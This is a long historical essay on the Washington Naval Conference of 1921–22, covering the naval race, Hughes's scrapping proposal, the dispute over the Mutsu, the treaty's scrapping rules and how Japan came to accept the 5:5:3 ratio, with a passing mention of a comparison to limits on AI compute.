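# The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22: how arms limits reassured rivals, and why AI compute is a weaker case

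## The naval race of 1916 to 1921 and the problem of reassurance

The United States called the Washington Naval Conference, where nine governments met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. The leading naval powers agreed to limit their battle fleets and tried to settle their disputes in East Asia and the Pacific. Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated with the United States over ships, while China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal joined the talks on East Asia. The best-known result, the Five-Power Treaty (also called the Washington Naval Treaty), ended a battleship race between Britain, the United States and Japan, and no new one began until the mid-1930s.

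Later generations have looked to the conference for lessons about other weapons. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), a collection of essays by historians, Ernest May recalls that sceptics in the early Cold War cited the naval treaties as proof that nuclear controls would need tight enforcement. Others later read them as a guide to missile talks with the Soviet Union. A newer comparison is with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Each case involves much the same puzzle of how rivals who distrust one another could come to feel safer by capping something they can count.

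### Why governments counted battleships

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships with the heaviest guns. Battleships had thick armour, while battlecruisers gave up some armour for speed. The negotiators of 1922 legally defined a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons of water or carried guns above 8 inches in calibre. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines fell within these limits and were classed as auxiliary ships.

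Naval officers of the period had grown up with the ideas of the American strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, and most of them expected a war at sea to be decided by one great battle between main fleets. Vice-Admiral Osmond de Beauvoir Brock, the deputy chief of Britain's naval staff, said bluntly that if the Americans had capital ships and Britain had none, Britain would lose. The American Congress had debated which capital ships to build in 1916. Beiriger (2017), in *Building a Navy ‘Second to None’*, describes a House of Representatives bill of that spring for five battlecruisers and no battleships. After the British and German fleets met at Jutland, where Britain lost several battlecruisers, the Senate proposed ten battleships. Beiriger does not think anyone can show how much the battle affected the outcome, but senators on both sides of the debate used it in their arguments.

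In 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, measured whole navies by the total tonnage of their capital ships. According to his speech in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, his naval advisers told him this was fair because a navy's smaller ships should be in reasonable proportion to its big ones. But David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, thought the age of the capital ship was already over. This disagreement matters because a count of battleships could reassure a rival only as long as the rival believed that battleships decided wars.

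### The three building programmes

The American programme came first, and it began while the United States was still neutral. In 1915 German submarines were sinking passenger ships and the British blockade was stopping American trade with continental Europe. President Woodrow Wilson, who had resisted naval expansion until then, asked for a large navy that December. The act he signed in August 1916 provided for ten battleships, six battlecruisers and ten scout cruisers, all to be started within three years. The Senate's version provided nearly $317 million for the first year alone, compared with $149 million in the previous year's bill. American entry into the war in April 1917 delayed the big ships because shipyards switched to building destroyers and other anti-submarine craft.

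Work picked up again after the armistice, when the original reason for it had gone. In 1919 Wilson proposed a further expansion that would have taken the American fleet past the British one. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) puts the proposal at more than 50 first-line vessels. That plan lapsed, but work on the 1916 ships continued. By November 1921 one of the sixteen capital ships was complete and the other fifteen were under construction, some more than 80 per cent finished. The government had spent over $330 million on the fifteen, which would have totalled 618,000 tons.

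Japan responded with the "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The Japanese navy had wanted such a force since 1907, and the American programme helped it get the money. Hughes's list of what Japan would have to give up included seven ships, totalling about 289,000 tons, that by late 1921 had been launched, were under construction or had their materials assembled. It also included eight ships that were only planned. The *Nagato*, already in service, brought the total to sixteen, the same number as in the American act.

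Britain still had the largest fleet in the world, but much of it was ageing. At the end of the war the government had finished one new battlecruiser, the *Hood*, of over 40,000 tons, and cancelled its three sister ships. Twelve of the American ships would be roughly equal to the *Hood*. Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded at Jutland, advised in 1919 that Britain needed at least twelve new capital ships to keep up. He also wanted sixteen capital ships stationed in the Pacific to hold off Japan, which would cost £14 million a year to run. Over the winter of 1920–21 the cabinet reluctantly decided to compete, expecting to build at least eight ships and perhaps twelve. By the time of the conference it had begun spending on four "super-Hoods", projected to total 172,000 tons.

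### What each government feared

American naval planners expected that any war in the Pacific would be with Japan. Their plan for it, known as Orange, had the battle fleet cross the ocean and fight on the far side, so they wanted a wide margin of strength. They also had to consider Britain, because the Royal Navy had recently interfered with American trade and Britain was Japan's ally under a treaty that had come up for renewal.

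Officers in Tokyo knew a good deal about War Plan Orange. Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, reports that in October 1920 they obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for the Pacific offensive. They inferred from such intelligence that the US Navy would need at least three ships to Japan's two to reach the western Pacific, cut Japan's sea trade and win by blockade. Japanese admirals therefore saw a fleet large enough to deny the Americans that margin as plainly defensive. It looked less defensive from Washington. Japan's own war plan opened with the capture of the American naval base on Luzon, in the Philippines, and a strong fleet would also give Japan a freer hand on the Asian mainland.

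British leaders were afraid of coming third in the naval race. Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, reminded the conference that the empire depended entirely on its sea communications, whereas America was "impregnable, solid, self-sufficient" (The Spectator, 1921). Even if Japan and the United States were building mainly against each other, Lloyd George said, one of those fleets might eventually be used against Britain. He also told his defence committee that a contest with the United States would bring the same tension as the one with Germany before 1914.

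### The pressure to stop

The bills for the naval race arrived during a slump. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to the historian John Maurer's essay *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, on which Washington could demand hard terms. Since August 1919 the cabinet had told the armed services to prepare their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for the next ten years, an instruction that became known as the Ten Year Rule. Newspaper owners who normally favoured the navy campaigned against "squandermania". Lloyd George told his new navy minister to cut spending even if the admirals had to "be told to go to hell".

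Japan was under even more strain. Its naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when it made up almost a third of all national spending. *Japan's Big Fleet*, a cable from Tokyo printed in the Auckland Star (1921), put spending on all armaments, including the army, at half the national revenue. The economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more that year. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and architect of the eight-eight plan, had already told a parliamentary committee in February 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" a competition with the United States.

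The United States was also in recession, but it had the world's largest economy and could have kept building. The pressure there was political. Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had fought to keep the country out of the League of Nations, wanted to disprove Wilson's claim that staying out would mean more armaments. He introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to a conference at which naval spending and building programmes "shall be substantially reduced". Congress adopted it overwhelmingly. President Warren Harding, who had called for "a big navy" only months before, sent the invitations. He still wanted his six battlecruisers, and told a friendly journalist that if the others refused to agree, the United States would race them.

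Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* that lack of money would have stopped the race without a treaty, since no legislature was going to pay for these fleets, and that the treaty may have been irrelevant. Maurer disagrees in his own chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, and his argument seems stronger. The British cabinet chose to build in the depths of the slump and despite its own Ten Year Rule. Lloyd George had already sought a naval agreement twice in 1919, at the Paris peace conference and through a special mission to Washington, and had failed both times. The ships were also getting harder to give up as construction advanced. Two of Japan's battleships were due for completion in 1922, and after another year's work perhaps seven more American ships would have been more than half finished.

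### The security dilemma

Britain had tried halting its own shipbuilding. When it cancelled the *Hood*'s sister ships and held down its naval budgets, its ambassador in Washington, Lord Grey, expected the Americans to follow its example, but they kept building.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the classic account of why restraint is so hard to start. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety. The security dilemma is that much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Some defences threaten no one, but a fleet strong enough to protect its own country's shipping can also raid a foreign coast, block foreign trade and cut off colonies, whatever its owners intend. The Pacific in 1920 was close to a textbook case, because the naval margin that American planners needed to defend the Philippines would also let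 them blockade Japan.

Jervis sets out the choice as a game with four outcomes. Applied to battleships, they are: everyone stops, everyone builds, a government builds while its rivals stop, or it stops while they build. If each government most wants everyone to stop, the game is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Even then, each may build for fear of being left behind. If each would prefer to build while the others stop, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and agreement is harder. The slump made a race more costly for everyone, which pushed the three governments towards the Stag Hunt, but it did not remove the fear of being left behind. Hughes described the result to the conference when he said that "one program inevitably leads to another".

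Fear was only one reason for the buildup. Wilson had wanted a fleet equal to Britain's partly to pressure London into accepting the League and sharing its leading place in the world. Many Japanese officers wanted a fleet to protect expansion in China. A rival that arms for such reasons may not disarm even if it feels safe. Jervis himself warns of this, citing British leaders in the 1930s who thought Hitler had limited grievances and tried to reassure him, although he was not afraid.

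### Two routes to reassurance

To reassure a rival is to lower its fear of attack, and Jervis's argument contains two quite different ways of going about it.

A government can offer its rival evidence that it does not want to attack. Words do little, because a government planning a war would say the same things. A costly signal is more convincing, because it is an act by which a hostile state would lose too much to want to copy it. Britain's halt in 1919 may have made so little impression partly because a hostile Britain that was short of money would have cancelled the same three ships. Evidence about motives also becomes less reliable over time, as ministers fall and opinions change. Jervis points out that no government can bind its successors to its own good intentions.

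The other way to reassure a rival is to give up some of the means of attack. The rival is then safer even if it still suspects the worst. But the state that disarms may be exposed if the other side cheats, and the limit has to cover weapons that an attacker would need.

In practice people often conflate intentions and capabilities. Katō Tomosaburō told the conference that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the British or American one and so, as The Spectator reported it, "had never contemplated an offensive war". He was offering Japan's limited means as proof of its peaceful motives. The inference is weak because a government whose navy is too small to defeat a rival outright can still plan to strike first, as the Luzon plan shows. It is therefore worth asking separately, for each part of the Washington bargain, what a rival could learn about the signing government's intentions and what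 power to attack that government lost.

### The agreements made at Washington

Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap American ships if Britain and Japan would scrap theirs, and twelve weeks of bargaining followed. He wanted to negotiate the Asian disputes alongside the ship limits because he thought settling them would remove reasons to arm, so the conference produced several separate agreements. France and Italy also signed the naval treaty, which allowed each of them 175,000 tons of capital ships, a third of the British or American allowance. France had asked for as large an allowance as Japan's but could not afford to build that many ships.

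| Agreement | Date | Parties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty | 13 December 1921 | United States, Britain, Japan, France | Respect for one another's Pacific islands; consultation in disputes |
| Shandong treaty | 4 February 1922 | Japan, China | Return of Shandong province to Chinese control |
| Five-Power Treaty | 6 February 1922 | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Limits on capital ships and aircraft carriers; a freeze on listed Pacific bases |
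| Submarine and gas treaty (never in force) | 6 February 1922 | The same five | Rules for submarine warfare; a ban on poison gas |
| Nine-Power Treaty | 6 February 1922 | The same five, with China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal | China's independence and territory; equal access to its trade |
| Chinese customs treaty | 6 February 1922 | The same nine | China's import tariffs |

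## Scrapping ships already built or under construction

The delegates who met on 12 November 1921 expected a morning of courtesies. They had spent the previous day, the anniversary of the armistice, at a ceremony in Arlington National Cemetery. After President Harding welcomed them, Hughes, who was presiding, told them which battleships he wanted destroyed. Members of Congress and some four hundred journalists were listening. One journalist, William Allen White, called it "the most intensely dramatic moment I have ever witnessed" (quoted in Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference*, 2020). K. K. Kawakami, a Japanese writer also reporting from Washington, wrote in *Japan's Pacific Policy* (1922) that Hughes made no attempt at oratory and that the foreign delegates stared at him in apparent bewilderment.

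### The proposal of 12 November

Hughes began with past failures. The peace conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 had both discussed limiting armaments, and both had ended by recommending that governments study the matter. He concluded that this conference needed a definite plan. He also thought it useless to regulate the naval race and wanted the powers to end it outright. His plan rested on four principles:

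1. The powers would abandon all their capital-ship programmes, including ships already under construction.
2. They would also scrap some of their older ships.
3. The plan would have regard to each power's existing naval strength.
4. Capital-ship tonnage would serve as the measure of a navy, with auxiliary ships allowed in proportion.

The third principle let the conference avoid arguing about how large a fleet each country needed. The US Navy's planning board had started from American needs and proposed "limits" that would have meant a bigger fleet. Assistant Secretary of the Navy Theodore Roosevelt Jr. and Admiral William Pratt instead started from the ships that existed, counting partly built ships according to their progress. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, published as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that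 the alternatives were "either competition in production or stopping where we are".

The powers would build no new capital ships for at least ten years, a pause called a naval holiday. After that, a government could replace a ship once it was twenty years old. No replacement could exceed 35,000 tons, and the replacement fleets could total no more than 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan.

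Hughes then proposed cuts to each fleet. The United States would give up the fifteen unfinished ships of its 1916 programme: six battlecruisers, seven battleships still on the slipways and two already afloat. It would also scrap every battleship older than the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*. Britain would cancel its four super-Hoods and scrap its older battleships up to the *King George V* class. Japan would give up the battleships *Mutsu*, *Tosa* and *Kaga*, the battlecruisers *Amagi*, *Akagi*, *Atago* and *Takao*, and everything older than the *Settsu*.

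| | New ships | Tons if completed | Older ships | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |
| All three | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 |

Hughes announced a total of 66 ships, but the separate lists add up to 70. The difference is almost certainly the four super-Hoods, which nobody had begun to build. His total of 1,878,043 tons still includes their 172,000 tons. Some of the old British ships had already been sent for scrapping.

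The totals exclude the eight ships that Japan had only planned. Kawakami thought this unfair because Britain received credit for four ships on which it had spent about $2.5 million, while Japan received none for the battleships *Kii* and *Owari*, which had already cost $15 million. With those two included, Japan's sacrifice would be 535,928 tons, not far short of Britain's.

If the others accepted, the United States would keep 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. The plan also set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the negotiators dropped them.

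### Why Hughes began with American ships, and in public

A month earlier, on his way to Washington, Katō Tomosaburō had told reporters in Honolulu that the powers with the strongest armaments should set an example by limiting their own (interview in New Zealand newspapers, Papers Past, *Washington Conference*). Kawakami likewise thought the conference would fail unless the American government took the initiative and proved its sincerity. The United States was the richest of the three powers and had the most new tonnage under construction. If Hughes had started with the ships Japan should scrap, he would have seemed to be protecting that lead. Instead he began with the American list, which was the longest and included ships on which Congress had already spent heavily.

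Hughes made the plan hard to refuse by announcing it in public. The figures would be in the next morning's newspapers, and any government that rejected the plan would have to explain to its taxpayers why it preferred to keep building. He also left the admirals no time to prepare objections. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May describes them as caught by surprise and powerless against the plan's instant popularity. May adds that the later conferences moved so slowly partly because naval officers had more say in them. Katō accepted the proposal in principle within days, though The Spectator reported that he wanted some tonnage details changed.

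Publicity also constrained Hughes. He had named the ships in front of members of Congress, so he could hardly withdraw the offer just because a British or Japanese delegate wanted some adjustment. That gave the other delegations some room to bargain, and Japan used it first.

### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

Hughes had listed the *Mutsu* as launched, meaning afloat but unfinished. The Japanese replied that it was a serving warship. According to Warshipsresearch (2017), a naval history blog, the Yokosuka navy yard laid the keel on 1 June 1918 and launched the hull on 31 May 1920, and the ship entered service on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the speech. The ship was also popular because the Japanese public had helped to pay for it. Katō pleaded for it, citing "intense feeling" throughout Japan, according to cables collected by Papers Past.

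Japan offered to scrap the old *Settsu* and keep the far more powerful *Mutsu* instead. The swap left Japan with ten ships and raised its official total only from 299,700 tons to 301,320, but it would have given Japan two very modern ships. Under the original plan each navy kept one: the American *Maryland*, the British *Hood* and the Japanese *Nagato*. The negotiators called such ships "post-Jutland" because their designers had been able to use the lessons of that battle.

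By the end of November the dispute over the *Mutsu* had brought the talks to a standstill. Hughes, Balfour and Katō discussed it privately from 12 to 14 December, with the British official Maurice Hankey taking notes. Navy General Board, a naval history site, reconstructs the bargaining from those notes. Hughes said on the first day that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would "have to build". On the second day he proposed to finish two battleships, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*. Balfour objected that Britain would then have nothing comparable, because the *Hood*'s designers had begun before Jutland and altered the plans afterwards as best they could. He asked for two of the super-Hoods. Katō had no instructions from Tokyo on this but was willing to agree at his own risk. The site infers from this that Japan wanted the *Mutsu* because of the American fleet and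 was not worried about the British one.

Hughes refused the super-Hoods because ships of that size would upset the equality between the British and American fleets. On 14 December Balfour offered to scrap four older battleships in return for them. Hughes asked him to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well. Balfour then gave up the super-Hoods for two new ships of 35,000 tons each, and Britain would scrap the four older ships once the new ones were finished.

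The exchange worked as follows:

- Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped the *Settsu*.
- The United States would finish two ships of 32,600 tons each and scrap the *Delaware* and the *North Dakota*, at 20,000 tons each. Its fleet stayed at 18 ships, but its total rose from 500,650 tons to 525,850.
- Britain would build two ships and scrap four, which would take it from 22 ships to 20.
- The long-term American and British ceilings went up from 500,000 tons to 525,000, in line with the new American total. Japan's went up from 300,000 to 315,000, which kept it at three-fifths of theirs.

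The American navy would have three post-Jutland ships and Japan two, while Britain would have its two new ships and the partly modern *Hood*. The powers had dealt with one Japanese battleship by allowing four more in other navies. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, was delighted. He said in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* that giving Britain and America ships of the same type had removed the menace of Japan's ships, and that the work would help British shipyards through the holiday. Japanese newspapers protested at the American ships, according to another cable in Papers Past.

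The episode also exposed a weakness in the fourth principle. Hughes had proposed to measure navies by tonnage, yet he told reporters on 15 December that the difference in tonnage here was small and the difference in efficiency considerable. The British and American navies also measured tonnage differently, so 35,000 tons by the British method came to about 37,000 by the American one. The treaty dealt with this difference by defining standard displacement as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water. It had no formula for efficiency, so three politicians had to settle that by bargaining, and they agreed to tell the press nothing while they did so. When Harding sent the treaties to the Senate two months later, he praised "open and simpler diplomacy", a phrase that fits the public speech of 12 November much better than the private talks in December.

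The powers finally gave up about 5 per cent less tonnage than Hughes had proposed, according to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The United States gave up 771,000 tons and Japan 415,000, both less than Hughes had proposed, while Britain gave up 591,000, slightly more.

### How to scrap a battleship

A government that laid up an old battleship could put it back into service in a crisis, so the negotiators had to specify what scrapping meant. The Five-Power Treaty listed by name the capital ships each power could keep. Britain, the United States and Japan had to dispose of all their others, "built or building", and make them unusable in combat.

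The work had two stages. First the owner had to make the ship incapable of warlike service, by removing or destroying:

- the guns and the revolving parts of the turrets, with the machinery that worked them;
- the range-finders and other instruments for aiming;
- all ammunition, mines and torpedoes;
- the wireless equipment;
- any platforms for aircraft;
- either the conning tower (the armoured post from which officers steered in battle) and all the side armour, or else the main engines.

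In the second stage the owner had to sink the ship permanently, break it up, or convert it into a target. Breaking it up required removing the boilers, machinery, armour, and the deck, side and bottom plating. Each power could keep only one target ship at a time.

The first stage had to be complete within six months of the treaty's entry into force and the second within eighteen. These periods began on the same day for everyone, so no government had to disarm first and hope that the others would follow. Five governments signed in February 1922, but the treaty took effect only when they had all deposited their ratifications, on 17 August 1923. The deadlines therefore fell in February 1924 and February 1925. Until then, a government could stop work on an unfinished hull and wait to scrap it.

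In one large exception to the scrapping rules, the treaty let each power build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, well above the normal limit of 27,000, and "in order to effect economy" use hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap. These carriers counted towards a separate ceiling on total carrier tonnage, which was 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. They could carry no gun above 8 inches and no more than eight guns above 6 inches, apart from anti-aircraft weapons. The United States converted two of its battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan chose the *Akagi* and the *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923 and the navy used the *Kaga* instead. Four of the hulls on Hughes's list therefore entered service as carriers.

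### The end of the USS *Washington*

The battleship *Washington* was almost spared from scrapping. The New York Shipbuilding Corporation laid its keel at Camden, New Jersey, on 30 June 1919 and launched it on 1 September 1921, ten weeks before the conference began. The design called for eight 16-inch guns and turret armour up to 18 inches thick.

Hughes proposed scrapping the *Washington* along with the rest of the 1916 programme in his speech of 12 November. A month later the bargain over the *Mutsu* saved it, and the official announcement of 15 December listed it as one of the two ships the United States would complete. Then Hughes suggested finishing whichever ships had cost the most so far, and the *West Virginia*, a sister ship, replaced it.

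Work stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, with the ship 75.9 per cent complete. The hull lay idle until November 1924, when the navy towed it out for use as a target. On the first day, two torpedoes, each with 400 pounds of explosive, and three one-ton bombs that narrowly missed did only minor damage and left the ship leaning three degrees. The ship stayed afloat even after the navy set off 400 pounds of TNT on board. Two days later, aircraft dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on it from 4,000 feet, and one went through. The battleships *New York* and *Texas* then sank it with fourteen shells from their guns, less than three months before the treaty's deadline. The navy concluded that its battleships' deck armour was too thin and that future battleships should have a triple bottom.

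### Was the scrapping a costly signal?

Sinking a three-quarters-built battleship is a weaker example than it seems of an act too expensive for a hostile state to copy.

The offer was conditional. The United States would scrap its ships "if this plan is accepted", and Hughes said that no power should have to make such sacrifices alone. If Britain and Japan had refused, he would have lost nothing, and Harding was ready for an arms race with them. Under the plan, the United States would give up 846,000 tons, and Britain and Japan would give up 1,032,000 tons between them. A government planning a war in the Pacific might have found that trade attractive.

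Some of these ships would probably never have fought anyway. About 43 per cent of the tonnage on Hughes's list belonged to older vessels. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 28 American, 30 British and 13 Japanese ships that were either pre-dreadnoughts, the type of battleship that HMS *Dreadnought* made obsolete in 1906, or early dreadnoughts that were not much better. As for the new ships, Krepon thinks the isolationist mood in Congress would have ruled out any vigorous building programme. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, found that the navy's planners adapted to treaty limits far more easily than to congressional neglect. If the Japanese expected Congress to stop paying for the ships, they had little reason to read Hughes's offer as a sign of goodwill.

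The same doubt applies to the other two powers. Navy General Board maintains that Britain formally ordered the super-Hoods just before the conference as bargaining chips and that the Treasury never meant to fund them. This is hard to reconcile with the cabinet's decision the previous winter to build, but the ships were certainly little more than drawings. Katō's admission in 1919 that Japan could not keep up suggests he already doubted the eight-eight plan, though it does not prove that he wanted to drop it. The Japanese naval men Kawakami interviewed on the afternoon of the speech were not astonished by the size of the cuts, because they had come prepared to make some and the American plan went only a little further than they had expected.

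One could conclude from this evidence that arms control merely ratifies decisions governments have already made. Andrade comes close to this view when he finds that disarmament conferences were less likely to succeed the more fundamental the tensions between the powers. If he is right, the governments that most need such agreements have the most trouble reaching them.

The claim that the treaty only ratified existing decisions is plausible for the battlecruisers and battleships that builders had barely begun, but much less so for a ship like the *Washington*, which was far along. Critics of the claim usually cite the money already spent, which Salmond, in an official report reproduced by Papers Past, put at $332 million for the fifteen American ships. That figure proves little on its own, because the money was gone whether or not the ships went to sea. The relevant comparison is between what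 the government still had to spend on a ship and what it would have got for it. For the ships furthest along, it would have got a first-rate battleship for a fraction of the full price, which even a thrifty Congress might have paid. A United States that meant to dominate the Pacific would therefore have given up a good deal by sinking the *Washington*.

Even so, such a country could build another. Kawakami considered this the most important objection. A nation with unlimited money and raw materials, he wrote, could scrap half a million tons today and start a gigantic programme tomorrow, but Japan could not. Its mines yielded ore for about 160,000 tons of pig iron a year, while its industry used some 1.3 million tons of iron and steel. When the United States embargoed steel exports in July 1917, work stopped on nearly all of the 300,000 tons of merchant shipping under construction in Japanese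 yards. The United States, as the richest power, could therefore reverse its sacrifice most easily, even though it scrapped the most. Japan would have found it harder to rebuild, but a Japanese government with hostile plans and an empty treasury would also have had every reason to sign.

The scrapping did provide time, because a government that changed its mind would need years to replace ships that had been sunk or broken up. The *Mutsu* had taken almost three and a half years from keel to commissioning, and the *Washington* was only three-quarters finished after more than two and a half. Britain laid down its two permitted ships, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*, at the end of 1922 and completed them in 1927. Japan could therefore distrust every American politician and still know that, apart from the two battleships allowed in the bargain and the two hulls that became carriers, the fifteen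 new ships would not appear off its coast in 1924. This reassurance came from the loss of the ships and did not depend on how anyone judged Hughes's motives.

The agreement also assured each of the three governments that the other two would stop building on the same terms. Britain's halt in 1919 had not stopped the Americans. By November 1921 all three governments were under financial strain and may have been looking for a way out, but each still needed that assurance.

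## The 5:5:3 ratio and how Japan came to accept it

Hughes had offered to stop the arms race at the fleets' existing strength, so the three governments had to agree on what that strength was. Under his proposal, Japan could keep three tons of capital ships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. People at the time wrote this as 5:5:3, 10:10:6 or 60 per cent. The Japanese navy had wanted 70 per cent since 1907, and Hughes needed a month to get agreement on the lower figure.

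### What counted as existing strength

In a November 1921 telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo, published by the U.S. State Department, Hughes maintained that the Americans had taken each fleet as it stood rather than choosing a ratio for Japan. According to the Australian Press Association's *The Five-Five-Three Ratio Based on Existing Strength*, a ship 50 per cent complete counted as half a ship of its size. By that rule the *Washington*, at 32,600 tons and about three-quarters built, would have added roughly 24,700 tons to the American total. Hughes wrote that Japan's strength came out nearer to 50 per cent of the American figure than to 60, and that he had suggested 60 "to be very liberal".

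Officers from the three navies met to check these sums. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes told the French ambassador on 5 December that the officers had no important disagreement about the figures but could not agree on whether unfinished ships should count. The tonnages on Hughes's own lists show how much difference this made. In the table below, the *Mutsu* counts as a finished ship, as Japan insisted it was.

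| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the older ones due for scrapping | 500,650 | 333,500 | 67% |
| All finished ships, old ones included | 728,390 | 493,328 | 68% |
| Finished ships without the older ones, plus all the new ships at full tonnage | 1,118,650 | 588,800 | 53% |

In finished ships alone, Japan already had about two-thirds of the American strength, and by that measure its request for 70 per cent was modest. Including the new ships lowered its share towards half, because the United States had listed more than twice as much new tonnage as Japan.

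Both ways of counting were defensible. Hughes considered the work already done on unfinished American ships "manifestly a part of her naval strength". If that work had not counted, a navy within a year or so of completing several battleships would have received no credit for giving them up. A Japanese officer could answer that an unfinished ship cannot fight, and that Hughes was counting ships he proposed to destroy.

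The American method also helped the United States against Britain. The finished ships that the treaty first let the Americans keep had only 86 per cent of the tonnage of Britain's. The Americans reached equality by counting unfinished ships, most of which never went to sea as battleships.

Katō Tomosaburō made a different argument in public. Soon after the conference opened, he told the press that Japan's geographical position entitled it to "slightly greater than 60 percent" and that it might want near equality in purely defensive types of ship. Hughes replied through his ambassador that any ratio based on general national needs would bring back competitive building. He was probably right, since a navy's needs depend on the fleets it may have to fight, so one government's increase would justify another's. The officers could at least check existing strength, but the resulting ratio still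 depended on which date was chosen and how unfinished ships were counted.

### The figures in the treaty

The Five-Power Treaty has two kinds of tonnage figure, which later accounts often mix up. It lists the ships each navy could initially keep, with their total tonnage, and sets a ceiling on the tonnage of the ships that would eventually replace them. The tonnages in the table come from the treaty's text.

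| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan / US | Japan / Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons first retained | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| Tons after the exchange over the *Mutsu* | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| Ceiling on replacement tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Only the tonnage ceilings matched the 5:5:3 ratio exactly, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Since no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, the ceilings allowed 15 American, 15 British and 9 Japanese battleships of the largest permitted size. Those fleets were still many years away because the naval holiday came first. In the meantime, once the Americans had finished their two extra ships, Japan would have about 57 per cent of their tonnage and a little over half of Britain's. Britain would stay ahead of the United States,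 by 16 per cent at first and 6 per cent later.

Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, gives the treaty's limits as 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which are the figures in Hughes's opening proposal.

### Japan's case for 70 per cent

Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack had to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. Sadao Asada, whose chapter in Goldstein and Maurer draws on Japanese naval records, explains that the 70 per cent demand was based on this belief.

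The arithmetic is short. If the attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, the defender is safe with anything more than two-thirds of the attacker's. Seventy per cent is just above that line and 60 per cent is below it:

- At 10 to 7, the attacker has 1.43 times the defender's strength, which is too little.
- At 10 to 6, the attacker has 1.67 times, which is enough.
- With the 525,850 American and 301,320 Japanese tons in the treaty's lists after the *Mutsu* exchange, the attacker has 1.75 times.

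The gap was small: 52,500 tons, a tenth of 525,000, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. But Asada writes that the Japanese navy saw it as the difference between victory and defeat.

Japanese officers described a 70 per cent fleet as "insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". As Tokyo understood War Plan Orange, American planners had reached much the same threshold from the attacker's side. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, reasoned that planners who start from the same premises and reliable data will reach the same conclusions, and that this was why the Americans pressed for 60 per cent and Japan for 70. If he was right, no ratio could satisfy both navies while the United States wanted to be able to fight its way to the Philippines, because any ratio that made Japan safe from the American fleet would also make that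 voyage too dangerous.

American officials later defended the ratio on other grounds. In the 1930s, when Japan was asking for equal limits, they argued in a telegram published by the State Department that equal fleets do not produce equal security. They said the Washington settlement had recognised that each power should be superior in its own waters. This principle is reasonable, but turning it into a ratio requires an estimate of how much strength a fleet loses by fighting far from home. The 50 per cent rule was Japan's estimate.

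The estimate was open to doubt. Japan's officers had supported it with war games and manoeuvres, but it had also helped them argue for a larger budget. When Japan's leaders adopted a national defence policy in 1907, the navy named the United States as its "hypothetical enemy" largely as a pretext for requesting more ships, and Asada calls this a "budgetary enemy". By 1918 a growing number of officers expected a real war with America, and they came to treat 70 per cent as a fixed requirement, which Asada thinks became an obsession.

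### What each power gained

The United States got a navy equal to Britain's without having to finish building it. It gave up the clear lead that its 1916 programme might have provided if Congress had paid for all of it. It also kept a margin over Japan that no Japanese government could reduce by building more battleships while the treaty lasted.

Britain formally accepted equality, a large concession for a country used to having the strongest navy in the world. But its position was worse than the size of its fleet suggested. In March 1921 a member of Parliament asked how many capital ships designed with the lessons of the war each navy would have by 1925 if building went ahead as planned. The answer was 18 for the United States, 11 for Japan and one for Britain (Hansard, 1921). The treaty removed almost all of that gap.

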